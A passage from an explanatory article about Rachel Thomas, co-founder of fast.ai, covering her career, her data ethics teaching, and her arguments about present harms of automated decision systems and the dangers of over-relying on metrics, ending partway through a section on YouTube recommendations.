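# Rachel Thomas on the present harms of AI, metrics and existential risk

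## Who is Rachel Thomas, and what has she built and taught?

Rachel Thomas is a mathematician, data scientist and teacher who writes about what artificial intelligence does to people. In 2016 she and the data scientist Jeremy Howard founded fast.ai, which offers free courses in building neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In 2019 the University of San Francisco opened its Center for Applied Data Ethics, with Thomas as its first director. Throughout her writing, she argues that AI and other automated systems already harm people, who often have no practical way to get a decision changed. She also argues that most current AI works by optimising metrics, the numbers people use to judge or steer a system, and that this is a basic weakness of the technology. In her view, fear of superintelligent machines draws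 money and attention away from these problems.

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. People who worry about it usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, or something even more capable. Two overlapping research communities study the dangers of AI. AI ethics is best known for work on present harms, the damage that deployed AI and other automated systems already do to people, and AI safety for work on loss of control and catastrophe. Thomas belongs to AI ethics, though she is impatient with it. In *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, Thomas (2026) complains that companies still often treat AI ethics as marketing, and that the field often prefers theoretical questions to actual suffering.

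### From mathematics to the technology industry

Thomas studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics as an undergraduate and earned her doctorate in mathematics at Duke University in 2010. While on a fellowship in graduate school, she built mathematical models of processes in cells. She then became a quantitative analyst in energy trading. In 2012, she was so captivated by machine learning that she abruptly moved across the country to San Francisco, as she recounts in *I was an AI researcher. Now, I am an immunology student* (Thomas, 2023). There she worked at Uber as an early data scientist and engineer. She also taught software engineering at Hackbright, which TEDxSanFrancisco describes as an all-women coding school.

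By 2015 the industry had left her burnt out and disillusioned, and she started a blog. Her first essay, *If you think women in tech is just a pipeline problem*, took nine months to research and write. According to the "pipeline" explanation, there is a shortage of women in technology because too few girls learn to code, so too few women ever apply. Thomas objected that people who talked this way ignored the adult women who were leaving their jobs because of mistreatment. Coding classes for girls can help with a shortage that begins at school, but they help much less if women who can already code keep leaving.

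The essay went viral, and Thomas (2025) says in *A Decade of Writing Stuff That People, To My Surprise, Actually Read* that it is still her most popular. She recalls that as a former mathematician she was used to having no readers. She kept writing on the subject, and her *Archive* of posts includes *Diversity Washing Makes Things Worse* (2015), *The Real Reason Women Quit Tech* (2016) and *Long Hours Are Discriminatory and Counterproductive* (2019). In her writing on AI, she later repeated, almost unchanged, her complaint that a popular topic crowds out people whom the industry is hurting now.

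### fast.ai, and why it matters who builds AI

In 2016 people usually got into deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, through a doctoral programme or a large technology company. Thomas and Howard wanted to open it to anyone who could write some code. They made free software and online courses, researched cheaper methods, and ran a forum where students helped one another. Howard writes in *What on earth is going on with AI?* that the two of them put in their own money, took no grants and avoided commercial activity to stay independent.

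Transfer learning made this practical. A student starts with a network already trained on a large general collection of data, then trains it a little further on a small set of examples from the task at hand. This takes less data and computing power than training a network from nothing, because much of what the network learned the first time carries over. Howard tried this on language, although specialists told him it would fail. He trained a network overnight on a single gaming graphics card to predict words in Wikipedia. The next day he trained it further on film reviews, and it judged whether a review was favourable more accurately than any published model.

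Howard did that research. Thomas taught and explained, and argued in public with companies that made the field look harder to enter than it was. In a 2018 series on AutoML, Google's product for automating machine learning, she disputed the idea that every data scientist needs a custom network design found by a computer search through many candidates. Such searches can use a lot of computing power, so the question mattered to people without access to it. In 2025, Thomas considered herself vindicated because transfer learning had become a cornerstone of the field and automated design search had not caught on. She also likes to cite a 2018 Stanford competition in which fast.ai beat Google and Intel as evidence that tight limits can make researchers inventive.

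Thomas wanted to widen access to AI because she holds that the people who build a technology determine which of its problems anyone notices. Her argument rests partly on expertise. Howard wrote in his post announcing fast.ai that only specialists in a field fully understand which of its problems matter most, have the data, and know what stands in the way of a solution. Thomas quotes the passage as core to fast.ai's mission, and adds that machine learning practitioners are dangerous in fields they know only superficially.

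A case Thomas recounts in an interview (Thomas 2026, *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*) supports this. A team used data on 22 million enzymes to train a model that predicts an enzyme's function, applied it to 450 enzymes of unknown function, and checked three in the laboratory. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* and looked sound. Then Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist who had studied one of the enzymes for over a decade, saw that the conclusion about it was wrong, because she had already disproved it experimentally. She looked further and found hundreds of errors. Of the supposedly new results, 135 were already in a public database.

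Besides expertise, Thomas also argues for including people from a wider range of backgrounds. The enzyme case doesn't support that claim, because microbiologists with identical upbringings could have caught the mistake. A better example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, both Black women, showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini had come to the subject after such software failed to detect her own face. The example leaves open how often a researcher's background leads to such a finding, and whether a good audit by anyone else would have found the same thing.

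One worry about teaching AI to everyone is that some students will misuse it. Thomas (2019) responds in *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics* that the danger lies in "a homogeneous and exclusive group designing technology that impacts us all". She points to Amazon, Palantir and Facebook, which hired people with elite credentials and still caused widespread harm. These examples show that elite credentials don't prevent harm, but wider access could also be dangerous. Nor has wider access produced the balance of power she hoped for. Ten years on, Thomas writes that a handful of billionaires at the top AI laboratories hold more power than ever.

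### The Center for Applied Data Ethics

Thomas did not expect training alone to be enough. Announcing the center in August 2019, Thomas wrote that changing individual behaviour would not fix badly aligned incentives or a lack of accountability, and that the field needed laws that corporate lobbyists had not written. The University of San Francisco (2019) announced a $750,000 gift from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Craigslist founder's organisation, to fund the first year. The center was part of the university's Data Institute. Thomas chose not to have it write AI ethics principles because many already existed.

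The center ran practical programs. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, gave the first public seminar. She described how she and Buolamwini had designed research to have effects outside universities, and their work has since appeared in lawsuits, bans and bills on facial recognition. In *Concerned about the impacts of data misuse?*, Thomas (2019) lists two more seminar speakers that autumn, a November weekend workshop to bring technologists and policy people together, and an evening course for working professionals. The university also made a data ethics course compulsory for its master's students in data science. The first three research fellows began full-time, one-year appointments during 2020. In *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows*, Thomas (2020) says their fields range from bioethics and anthropology to computer science and political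 philosophy.

Ali Alkhatib, one of those early seminar speakers, later took over as director. The center changed its name to the Center for AI & Data Ethics in 2023, according to the University of San Francisco's *Who We Are*.

### The Practical Data Ethics course

The evening class ran in early 2020, and Thomas put a version online, free, that August. Thomas (2020), in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course*, used that title for it, but it also goes by Practical Data Ethics, the name in the USC Libraries' *Fast.AI Practical Data Ethics*. It has no prerequisites. She chose topics that were urgent and "causing real harm right now", and put two of them ahead of any theory, so that students would have cases in mind when they met the philosophy. The *Syllabus* has six lessons:

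1. Disinformation, with readings on how recommendation algorithms can learn to discredit the news media. Students who code can take an optional lab on generating text with a language model.
2. Bias and fairness: the competing definitions of fairness, the different sources of bias, and what reduces each.
3. Ethical foundations and practical tools. Students read several philosophical approaches, then a toolkit of workplace practices from the Markkula Center, an applied ethics institute.
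4. Privacy and surveillance, including phone apps that track location and police databases of faces.
5. The business ecosystem behind these problems, from venture capital's demand for very fast growth to an over-emphasis on metrics. Thomas's own essay on metrics is required reading here.
6. Algorithmic colonialism, her heading for companies that deploy technology in other countries and extract data and profit with little knowledge of the place.

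Neither AGI nor human extinction is on any of the reading lists.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, is required reading for the lesson on bias and gives a good idea of the level. It proposes that whoever releases a dataset should attach a document to it, much as manufacturers do with electronic components. The document answers set questions about why and how the data were collected, whom they leave out, and which uses would be unsuitable. A team training a diagnostic model on hospital records, for example, could learn from a datasheet that the records miss patients who are still waiting for a diagnosis. The usual accuracy test would not reveal this, because it uses a held-back portion of the same records, which leaves out the same people. But the method depends on whoever fills in the form knowing what is missing and being willing to write it down.

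Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said the company fired her, and Google said she resigned. Thomas had already made the datasheets paper required reading, and she has continued to recommend Gebru's work publicly. In the 2026 interview, Thomas says she loves the datasheets paper and connects it to her main caveat about AI, that its users must state what their data contain and lack.

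The course aimed to teach students to understand the effects of data misuse, distinguish types of bias, investigate how algorithms shape and manipulate people's lives, and spot the likely risks of a proposed product. Students were also meant to leave with techniques they could use at work. Thomas did not claim that this covered the whole field. *Ethics in Data Science MSDS course*, which introduces an eight-week version for master's students, cites an analysis of over a hundred technology ethics syllabuses that found great variety in what they taught.

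Thomas wrote a chapter on data ethics with Howard and Sylvain Gugger for their fast.ai textbook, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch* (2020). It cuts the course down to four topics: recourse and accountability, feedback loops, bias, and disinformation. Recourse is a practical way for a person to get an automated decision changed, and a feedback loop is a process in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. The chapter does not treat privacy and algorithmic colonialism separately. It comes third in the book, before most of the technical material, so people who came only to learn programming meet it early if they read in order. Thomas also recorded a lesson for the main fast.ai programme, *Bonus: Data ethics*, which draws partly on the chapter and works through case studies. Because the chapter is joint work, her solo essays are a safer guide to her own views.

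### Immunology, and the return to AI

In January 2023 Thomas began a master's degree in immunology, having already taken seven online courses in the subject and made more than 2,000 flashcards. At the time, she said she was fascinated by the new field and meant to apply her machine learning and ethics skills to it eventually. Three years later, she said she had burned out from pushing back against companies with far more money and reach. Both explanations may well be true. She did not leave her old field completely. Nickels (2023), in *Professor Rachel Thomas*, still describes her as a professor of practice in data science at Queensland University of Technology in October 2023, and she kept publishing about AI, increasingly on its use in medicine.

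She finished the degree, in microbiology and immunology, and decided in 2025 to return to AI. She works for Answer.AI, a research and development company whose founding chief executive is Howard. She describes it as what fast.ai grew into while she was away. In the title of the August 2026 post announcing the move, she wrote that she had "just joined", although she had told an interviewer in February that she worked for an AI startup. Another post, dated 20 October 2026, is titled *Update: I've returned to fast.ai*.

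At Answer.AI she works on SolveIt, a programming notebook where people can ask an AI model questions and edit its replies directly. The name comes from George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), which divides problem-solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back at the result. Thomas argues that a chatbot that goes straight from request to finished answer lets people skip the thinking that would have taught them the problem. As a result, they can't judge the answer and are less prepared for the next problem that builds on it. SolveIt is meant to slow this process down by keeping the steps small and giving the user control over each one.

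The reasoning is plausible, but it describes what the designers intend. Only a comparison of the two groups could settle whether SolveIt's users understand more than a chatbot's users. Thomas also has a stake in the answer, since Answer.AI sells courses built around the method. When an audience member asked about interesting AI tools, she named SolveIt and called her own answer biased.

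## How, in her account, do AI systems already harm people?

Thomas listed the harms that worry her most in a January 2019 essay, *Five Things That Scare Me About AI*. She fears that institutions use algorithms with no way to correct mistakes, that AI makes it easier for people not to feel responsible, and that it magnifies bias. She also fears the results of optimising a metric above all else, a concern she later developed into a separate argument, and she says the biggest technology companies are not accountable to anyone.

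Thomas (2023) returned to these harms in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, the text of a talk from late 2021. She stressed that automation lets an institution repeat the same decision cheaply and at enormous scale. She argued that all of this tends to move power from the people affected to whoever runs the system. Whether a particular program counts as AI doesn't interest her, because she thinks the same things go wrong with simple and complicated programs. Some of her main examples involve no machine learning.

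### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Thomas returns most often to a case from Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and needs an aide to help her get out of bed, use the bathroom and eat. The state began using software to work out how much care people like her would receive, and her help suddenly fell by 20 hours a week. When Dobbs asked why, officials told her only that the algorithm had determined it. Thomas says Dobbs had no way to appeal. A long court case uncovered errors in the software that had wrongly reduced care for people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. Dobbs got her hours back.

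Thomas presents this as a story about a bug, but the Arkansas judge who blocked the system in 2018 did so because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. If anything, this strengthens her point, because the patients noticed the mistake straight away but needed lawyers and a procedural failing by the state to get rid of the system.

Thomas gives two reasons why such systems so often lack an appeals process. Institutions tend to automate to save money, and appeals cost money. People also tend to assume that computers don't make mistakes. In *Ethics for Data Science*, a recorded lecture, she describes a public radio reporter whose landlord told him that his background check listed firearms convictions, though he had none. The reporter made dozens of calls and got nowhere until he mentioned his job and said he would be writing about the problem. She also cites a large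 study of credit reports by the US Federal Trade Commission, in which 26% of people had at least one mistake in their files and 5% had errors that could be devastating. Those figures indicate how common errors are, while most of her other cases show only how badly an error can hurt someone.

### Passing the blame, and doing it at scale

Brant Fries, the professor who created the Arkansas algorithm, earns royalties from it. A journalist asked him whether someone should explain its decisions to the people who lose care. He said that someone probably should, and that he should probably also dust under his bed. Later he said it was someone else's job, and he blamed state policymakers for the errors. Thomas points out that the policymakers could in turn blame whoever implemented the software. She takes from the researcher danah boyd the idea that algorithms extend bureaucracy, which has always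 helped officials avoid responsibility, so software gives people one more thing to blame.

It can also let absurd errors pass without anyone objecting. An auditor found that a California gang database included 42 people who were under one year old when police added them. According to the records, 28 of them had admitted to being in a gang. Thomas worries more about errors that are harder to spot.

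Her main example of scale is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits and automatically sent them debt notices. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits until June. Averaging makes it look as though this person earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. The system then raised a debt, and the person had to disprove it with documents that, Thomas says, most people did not have.

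Thomas reports that the government went from issuing 20,000 debts a year, when the process was more manual, to 20,000 a week. She writes that the scheme created unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people and drove some to suicide. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that it had been neither fair nor legal. The calculation did not require AI, and a clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but automation repeated it on a much larger scale.

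Scale also does harm because everyone who uses the same software makes the same mistake. Thomas borrows an example from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. A college student with bipolar disorder applied for summer jobs bagging groceries. Every store used the same personality test and rejected him. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten managers decided independently and each had an 80% chance of rejecting him, he would have about an 89% chance of at least one offer. If all ten stores relied on one test with the same 80% chance of rejecting him, his chance of an offer would be 20%.

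### "Humans are biased too"

When Thomas teaches this material, people often object that humans make mistakes and are biased too. Alex P. Miller, then a doctoral candidate at the Wharton business school, made the case for algorithms in *Want Less-Biased Decisions?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2018). He complained that critics rarely ask how well the same institutions would work without algorithms, and he cited five studies. In one, automated mortgage underwriting predicted default more accurately than human underwriters did, and approval rates rose, especially for underserved applicants. In another, researchers estimated that an algorithm could reduce jailing before trial in New York City by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The other three concerned hiring, child-welfare screening and the choice of company directors.

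The hiring study is the most persuasive, because a company used the algorithm to choose whom to interview. Cowgill found in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that the algorithm's candidates were 14% more likely to pass interviews and receive a job offer, and were more productive once hired. The gains came from people whom the company's past screening had judged inconsistently and with bias, such as graduates of non-elite colleges and applicants without referrals. The New York figure is weaker evidence, because it comes from a model of what would have happened if judges had followed the algorithm.

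Thomas (2018) replied twelve days after Miller's article appeared. She agreed that people are very biased, but objected that his studies compare people and algorithms as if they were used in the same way. In practice, she wrote, algorithms run at a larger scale, often without any appeal, and staff may not feel comfortable overruling them even when the rules allow it. Miller had acknowledged the complaint that algorithms are opaque and unaccountable, but then discussed only bias. Thomas also thought he was asking too little, and wanted people and software to make better decisions together instead of choosing the less terrible of two options.

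Besides Arkansas, she cited a benefits system in Colorado that contained more than 900 incorrect rules and denied public health insurance to pregnant women. She also cited COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled 45% of the Black defendants high risk, compared with 24% of the white defendants. Later research found it no more accurate than a simple formula with two variables, or than untrained people recruited online. This complicates both writers' arguments. Courts gain little from software that does no better than members of the public, but that doesn't mean judges do any better.

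Miller has the better evidence on average accuracy and bias, at least for the systems he chose. Thomas's cases can't show how often automated systems fail, or how often the officials before them did. But none of the results Miller reports covers whether someone wrongly refused a loan or a job can get the decision changed, so they don't refute her main complaint.

Thomas lists Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as a case of AI encoding bias. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan told Communications of the ACM that the tool had learned from human decisions and so revealed that Amazon's hiring staff were biased against women, which he thinks should worry us even more than the algorithm does. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes research in which people reduced the bias in an algorithm's ratings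 by correcting its decisions. The result is encouraging, but it depends on people being able to see and change the ratings, as Thomas wants.

### How a feedback loop works

When asked whether biased algorithms simply reflect the world, Thomas answers that they also help shape it. Her usual example is software that recommends where police should patrol. Sending more officers to a neighbourhood can lead to more arrests there, and the software then bases its next recommendation on those arrests.

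In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, and the police have 100 patrols to divide between them. For some historical reason, they send 60 to district A and 40 to district B. Each patrol makes ten arrests a year wherever it is, so the police record 600 arrests in A and 400 in B. If they then allocate patrols in proportion to arrests, A gets 60 again and B gets 40. The original error persists, and each year's figures seem to confirm that the split is right.

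Now suppose the police move ten patrols each year to whichever district looks worse. In the second year the split is 70 to 30, and arrests are 700 to 300. By the fifth year all 100 patrols are in A, and there are no arrests in B even though it has just as much crime.

The rule that turns data into patrols therefore determines whether a loop preserves an error or makes it grow. Thomas usually describes loops that make it grow. The example also assumes that police learn about crime only by patrolling. But victims also call the police, and their reports can make the data more accurate if people in both districts are equally willing to call. Thomas also mentions several papers showing that, even without a loop, a model can come out more biased than the data used to train it.

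### Why explanations and equal accuracy are not enough

Many computer scientists hoped to solve these problems by finding ways to explain algorithms' results, or by making algorithms equally accurate for different groups. Thomas supports both aims but thinks they aren't enough. Someone who asks why a bank refused them a loan usually wants to know what they could change to get one. Thomas uses the computer scientist Berk Ustun's term "actionable recourse" for this, and adds that there must also be a way to change the decision.

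A French case shows the difference between having an explanation and having recourse. An algorithm for calculating food benefits made errors in at least 60,000 cases, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Thomas cites. One woman's case manager agreed that there was a bug and that she deserved the money, but had no power to restore it.

Thomas begins her discussion of equal accuracy with *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classified faces as male or female. IBM's product was 99.7% accurate on light-skinned men and 65% accurate on dark-skinned women. Some people concluded that companies just needed more photographs of dark-skinned women, a response Thomas calls superficial. Police in several US cities have used face recognition to identify people protesting against police racism. She considers this unethical whether or not the software works. A false match can lead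 to the wrong person's arrest, while a correct one threatens the right to protest, and better accuracy fixes only the first problem. Her argument is most convincing for people who only marched, and she does not address the harder case of someone who assaulted another person at a protest.

Accuracy figures also apply only when people use the software properly. In her lecture, she describes New York police who got no matches from a photograph of a suspect. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a picture of Harrelson instead.

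Some evidence supports her view that technical fairness doesn't go far enough. The Berkman Klein Center's *Machines don’t necessarily fix our biases, they mirror them* (2019) reports an analysis in which many common methods for making algorithms less biased did little to address inequality.

Thomas favors contestability, which means designing a system from the start so that people can question and dispute its results. She likes the call for a "meaningful opportunity for timely appeal" in the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for how platforms remove content. Automated replies and answers that take several months don't meet that standard. Good appeals require staff, which reduces the savings from automation, so institutions that automated to cut costs are unlikely to offer them unless someone forces them to.

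### Whose knowledge counts in medicine

*Medicine's Machine Learning Problem*, published in *Boston Review* (Thomas, 2021), applies these ideas to health care. It begins with a King's College London study that used a symptom-tracking app to measure how long COVID-19 lasts. The study estimated that only 2% of patients had symptoms for more than 12 weeks, while other studies put the share with symptoms lasting months at 20 to 40%. Many of the people who stayed ill had dropped out of the count because they stopped using the app, which left out their symptoms and was frustrating to use. The Atlantic (2021) also lists this study among those that made avoidable errors, though neither account shows how much of the gap came from people leaving. Thomas sees the underlying problem as one of power, because the people whose lives an algorithm changes usually have no say in building it.

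In her 2025 talk *AI & medicine*, Thomas describes Ilene Ruhoy, a neurologist whose doctors told her she was stressed and anxious while a seven-centimetre tumour grew in her brain. Almost one in three patients with brain tumours had to see a doctor at least five times before getting an accurate diagnosis. Software that reads brain scans won't help these patients if no doctor orders a scan. A model trained on medical records also learns from what earlier doctors chose to believe.

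Medical AI does not have to sideline patients, however. Mullainathan (2021) presented an algorithm trained on patients' own reports of pain instead of radiologists' gradings. It found a signal in knee X-rays that doctors had overlooked and that helps explain why disadvantaged patients report more pain. The example also supports Thomas's advice to look hard at what goes into a model.

More recent evidence about patients is mixed. In the 2025 talk, Thomas cites investigations into the use of algorithms to cut needed care in Medicare Advantage, the private version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. The Sick Times' *New AI tools are helping some people manage Long COVID* (2025) describes Taylor H., a 26-year-old who had been largely confined to bed for about two years. Doctors and tens of thousands of dollars of tests had done little for her. She now puts detailed questions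 to an AI app that scans her medical records, and says she finally has a clearer picture of what is happening in her body. One patient's impression can't establish that the app is right. But her case differs from the insurers' on a test that Thomas takes from the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who suggests asking how an AI system shifts power. Taylor H. chose her app and can ignore it, whereas insurers use their algorithms on patients.

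Thomas wants patients and others affected by a system to help design and run it. Research on long COVID offers some support for this. Vastag (2025), in *Centering Patients in Long COVID Research*, notes that patients coined the term "long COVID" and have published some of the most influential research on the condition. The epidemiologist Ziyad Al-Aly told a National Institutes of Health conference in 2024 that patients "have been right all along". For other kinds of software, Thomas recommends a University of Washington guide to assembling panels of people designers tend to overlook, such as former prisoners or people who don't drive. Such a panel might catch a bad assumption, but it would probably have missed the bug in Arkansas, where patients needed someone who would listen after the software went wrong.

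### Companies that answer to no one

Thomas's gravest case is Facebook in Myanmar, where people used the platform to dehumanise an ethnic minority and incite violence against it. She writes that people warned Facebook executives about this in 2013, 2014 and 2015, and that one warning compared Facebook's possible role to that of radio in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Facebook had two Burmese-speaking contractors at the start of 2015 and added two more that year. Thomas writes that in 2018 the UN "ruled" that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide in Myanmar. This slightly overstates what happened, because the phrase came from the head of a UN fact-finding mission, who was speaking to reporters about social media, not issuing a legal ruling.

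She contrasts this with Germany, where parliament had passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove certain content (Born 2017). By Thomas's account, Facebook hired 1,200 contractors in Germany in under a year, while in Myanmar it hired "dozens" in 2018, five years after the first warnings. She suggests that a large, credible fine may be the only thing the company responds to. Germany is also a far richer advertising market, so the comparison can't isolate the law's effect, but the timing suggests that the law mattered.

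The harder problem is that a German law protects only people in Germany. Myanmar's own military was carrying out the violence, so the authorities there were unlikely to fine Facebook for hosting incitement. Chakravorti argues in *The Disinformation Paradox* that regulating online content at home may even make matters worse elsewhere. This could happen, for example, if a company moved its moderators to the countries that impose fines.

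Thomas sees the same neglect of other countries in the spread of disinformation. *Disinformation* (Thomas, 2020) notes that people in France raised major concerns in 2006 and 2017 about YouTube promoting paedophilia, but the company acted only in 2019, after a *New York Times* article and the loss of big American advertisers. Introducing a talk by the researcher Renée DiResta, Thomas calls disinformation a problem of the whole ecosystem that no single software feature will fix. The proposals DiResta surveyed therefore covered advertising, competition and privacy law.

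She also expected language models to make it worse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but at first released only a smaller version because it feared misuse. In a course that year, Thomas taught that such models could produce enough convincing fake prose to drown out real people. She called the staged release controversial but didn't say whether OpenAI was right, and she covered digital signatures and other ways to verify who wrote something. In the fast.ai post about the decision, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) guessed that copying the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily afford but a small group trying to defend itself could not. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

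Thomas wants governments to regulate technology companies. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2, has since urged caution about this because governments are "loathe to subsequently give that power back", as the programmer Simon Willison quotes him. Thomas's model for regulation is car safety. Early cars had metal dashboard knobs that lodged in people's skulls and steering columns that impaled drivers. Manufacturers blamed drivers and did not want anyone to collect crash data. Campaigners took decades to win seat belt laws, crash tests and proper records. Software errors are harder to count than crashes, which leave wrecks. A person who loses care or a job because of a software error may never learn that it was the cause, so regulators would first have to make institutions record and report their mistakes.

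## Why does she call reliance on metrics a fundamental challenge for AI?

One of the five fears Thomas listed in January 2019 was about metrics, and that September she developed it into a full argument in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019). She began with Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. She wrote that people were optimising metrics long before computers, but that most current AI does little else, and does it so efficiently that it increases the old dangers.

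The essay is mostly a set of cases. She and David Uminsky, a mathematician who directed the university's Data Institute, expanded it into a paper for a 2020 data ethics conference and posted a preprint. The journal *Patterns* published the paper in 2022 as *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*. The paper adds a mathematical account of training and three remedies, and discusses more of the earlier research.

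### Why training invites the problem

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, written together as θ. To train it, engineers choose a loss function J(θ), which combines the network's mistakes on the training examples into a single number. An algorithm then repeatedly makes small changes to θ that lower J. For a network that labels photographs, J is often the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label. The loss for one photograph is 0.69 if p is 50% and 0.11 if p is 90%.

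Thomas thinks Goodhart's law applies to AI with more force than to schools or hospitals, because an algorithm's metric is a target from the start. Exam results existed before anyone used them to judge teachers, so they could have been a good measure at first. The objective function J has no earlier period when it was only a measure, and a goal that J leaves out can't influence the algorithm at all.

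Thomas and Uminsky also give the mathematical definition of a metric, a kind of distance that must, among other things, be the same in both directions. Many cost functions used in machine learning don't meet this requirement. Cross-entropy, the general form of the photograph cost, compares the true probabilities with the predicted ones, and swapping them changes the result. If the truth is 90–10 and the prediction is 50–50, cross-entropy is 0.69, but if they are swapped it is 1.20. The argument still holds, because Goodhart's law applies to any number people try to raise or lower, whether or not it is symmetric.

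The argument depends on a gap between J and what people want. In chess there is almost no gap, because the makers of a chess program want it to win. The challenge is fundamental only where nobody can write the goal down exactly, but that includes most of what Thomas cares about, such as health, education and news.

### A stroke model that found something else

Metrics are usually proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Thomas's best example comes from Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the items in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a cause of strokes. The model had picked out people who use a lot of health care, because its data recorded a stroke only when someone had reached a doctor, got the right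 tests and been given a billing code for stroke.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people have a stroke in each of two towns. Doctors diagnose nine of the ten in one town but only five in the other, where fewer people can afford a visit. A model trained on the records will match the diagnosis rates of 0.9% and 0.5%, and so will rate people in the poorer town as less likely to have a stroke, even though the risk is the same in both.

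The billing code was a poor measure of strokes from the start, so this isn't strictly a case of Goodhart's law, in which a good measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. Better data would help here, but a measure that people are gaming may become unreliable again however well someone collects the data.

### Gaming, and a target that saved lives

In the early 2000s the government rated English hospitals partly on how many emergency patients they dealt with within four hours. The share of patients waiting longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But some hospitals had cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring. Others left patients in queues of ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, while only 69% of patients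 surveyed said they had been seen that quickly.

This is solid evidence of gaming, but it doesn't show that the target did more harm than good. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the policy shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, led doctors to treat and admit more of them, and cut mortality by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, which draws on an earlier version of the same research, reports a smaller fall in the share of patients who died within a year, from 9% to 8.7%. Even that meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Gwyn Bevan, who had helped document the gaming, argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that they had not.

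Hospitals can falsify some of their waiting times and still shorten the rest. Thomas says she doesn't oppose metrics but is alarmed by what happens when people overemphasise them, and the English evidence is compatible with that. But she collects cases where metrics failed, and those cases can't show how often a target is still worth having when people game it.

In Thomas's essay-grading example, the metric that people can game is built into the software. Automatic graders mainly measure things like sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, so computer-generated gibberish with enough sophisticated words scores well. The software also gave students in mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did. Thomas suggests that the students may have memorised chunks of text.

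Thomas repeatedly cites teachers who lost their jobs because of an algorithm. The best known is Sarah Wysocki, whom the Washington, D.C. school system fired in 2011 despite praise from colleagues. Her pupils' scores had risen less than a statistical model predicted, and she suspected that cheating at their previous school had inflated their starting scores.

In an invented example, a class arrives with a true level of 60, but last year's teacher altered the answer sheets, so the records say 75. The new teacher raises the pupils to 70. They have gained 10 points, but the system scores her at minus 5 because it compares 70 with 75. Last year's teacher may have earned a bonus. If the new teacher cheats as well, she keeps her job and passes an even larger problem to the next teacher. The software subtracts correctly throughout, so a more accurate algorithm wouldn't have helped her; she needed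 someone with the power to investigate where the 75 came from.

### Short-term numbers and manipulated choices

Wells Fargo, an American bank, wanted lasting relationships with its customers and chose to measure them by cross-selling, the number of products each customer held. Under intense pressure to raise that number, staff opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. Thomas uses this case to show that metrics encourage short-term thinking, because clicks and quarterly sales are easier to count than trust. It is at least as much an example of staff gaming a metric and, like the hospital and Robodebt examples, it involves no AI.

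Her point about where the data come from bears more directly on AI. Technology companies treat clicks and time spent on a site as signs of what people want, but they collect this data on sites built to influence what people do. The paper cites a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites that found 1,818 dark patterns, designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make, such as a countdown timer on an offer that never expires. If the timer makes more people buy, those purchases will look like evidence that they wanted the product. Thomas cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares recommendation algorithms to a school cafeteria that notices children like sugar, fat and salt and automatically serves them more. The record of what the children ate is accurate, but it doesn't show what they would choose from a better menu.

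### What later research found about YouTube

The essay relies most on the example of YouTube. Thomas lists Google's algorithm "contributing to radicalizing people into white supremacy" among the scariest examples of algorithms running amok. Google, which owns YouTube, had written that people who watch more are happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, said that relying on watch time gave conspiracy theories an advantage, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

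Chaslot also collected 84,695 videos in one week of 2019 and counted how many channels each was recommended from. A video by the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election was an extreme outlier. Thomas writes that this "strongly suggests" the broadcaster had gamed the algorithm, though the outlier alone does not show what caused it.

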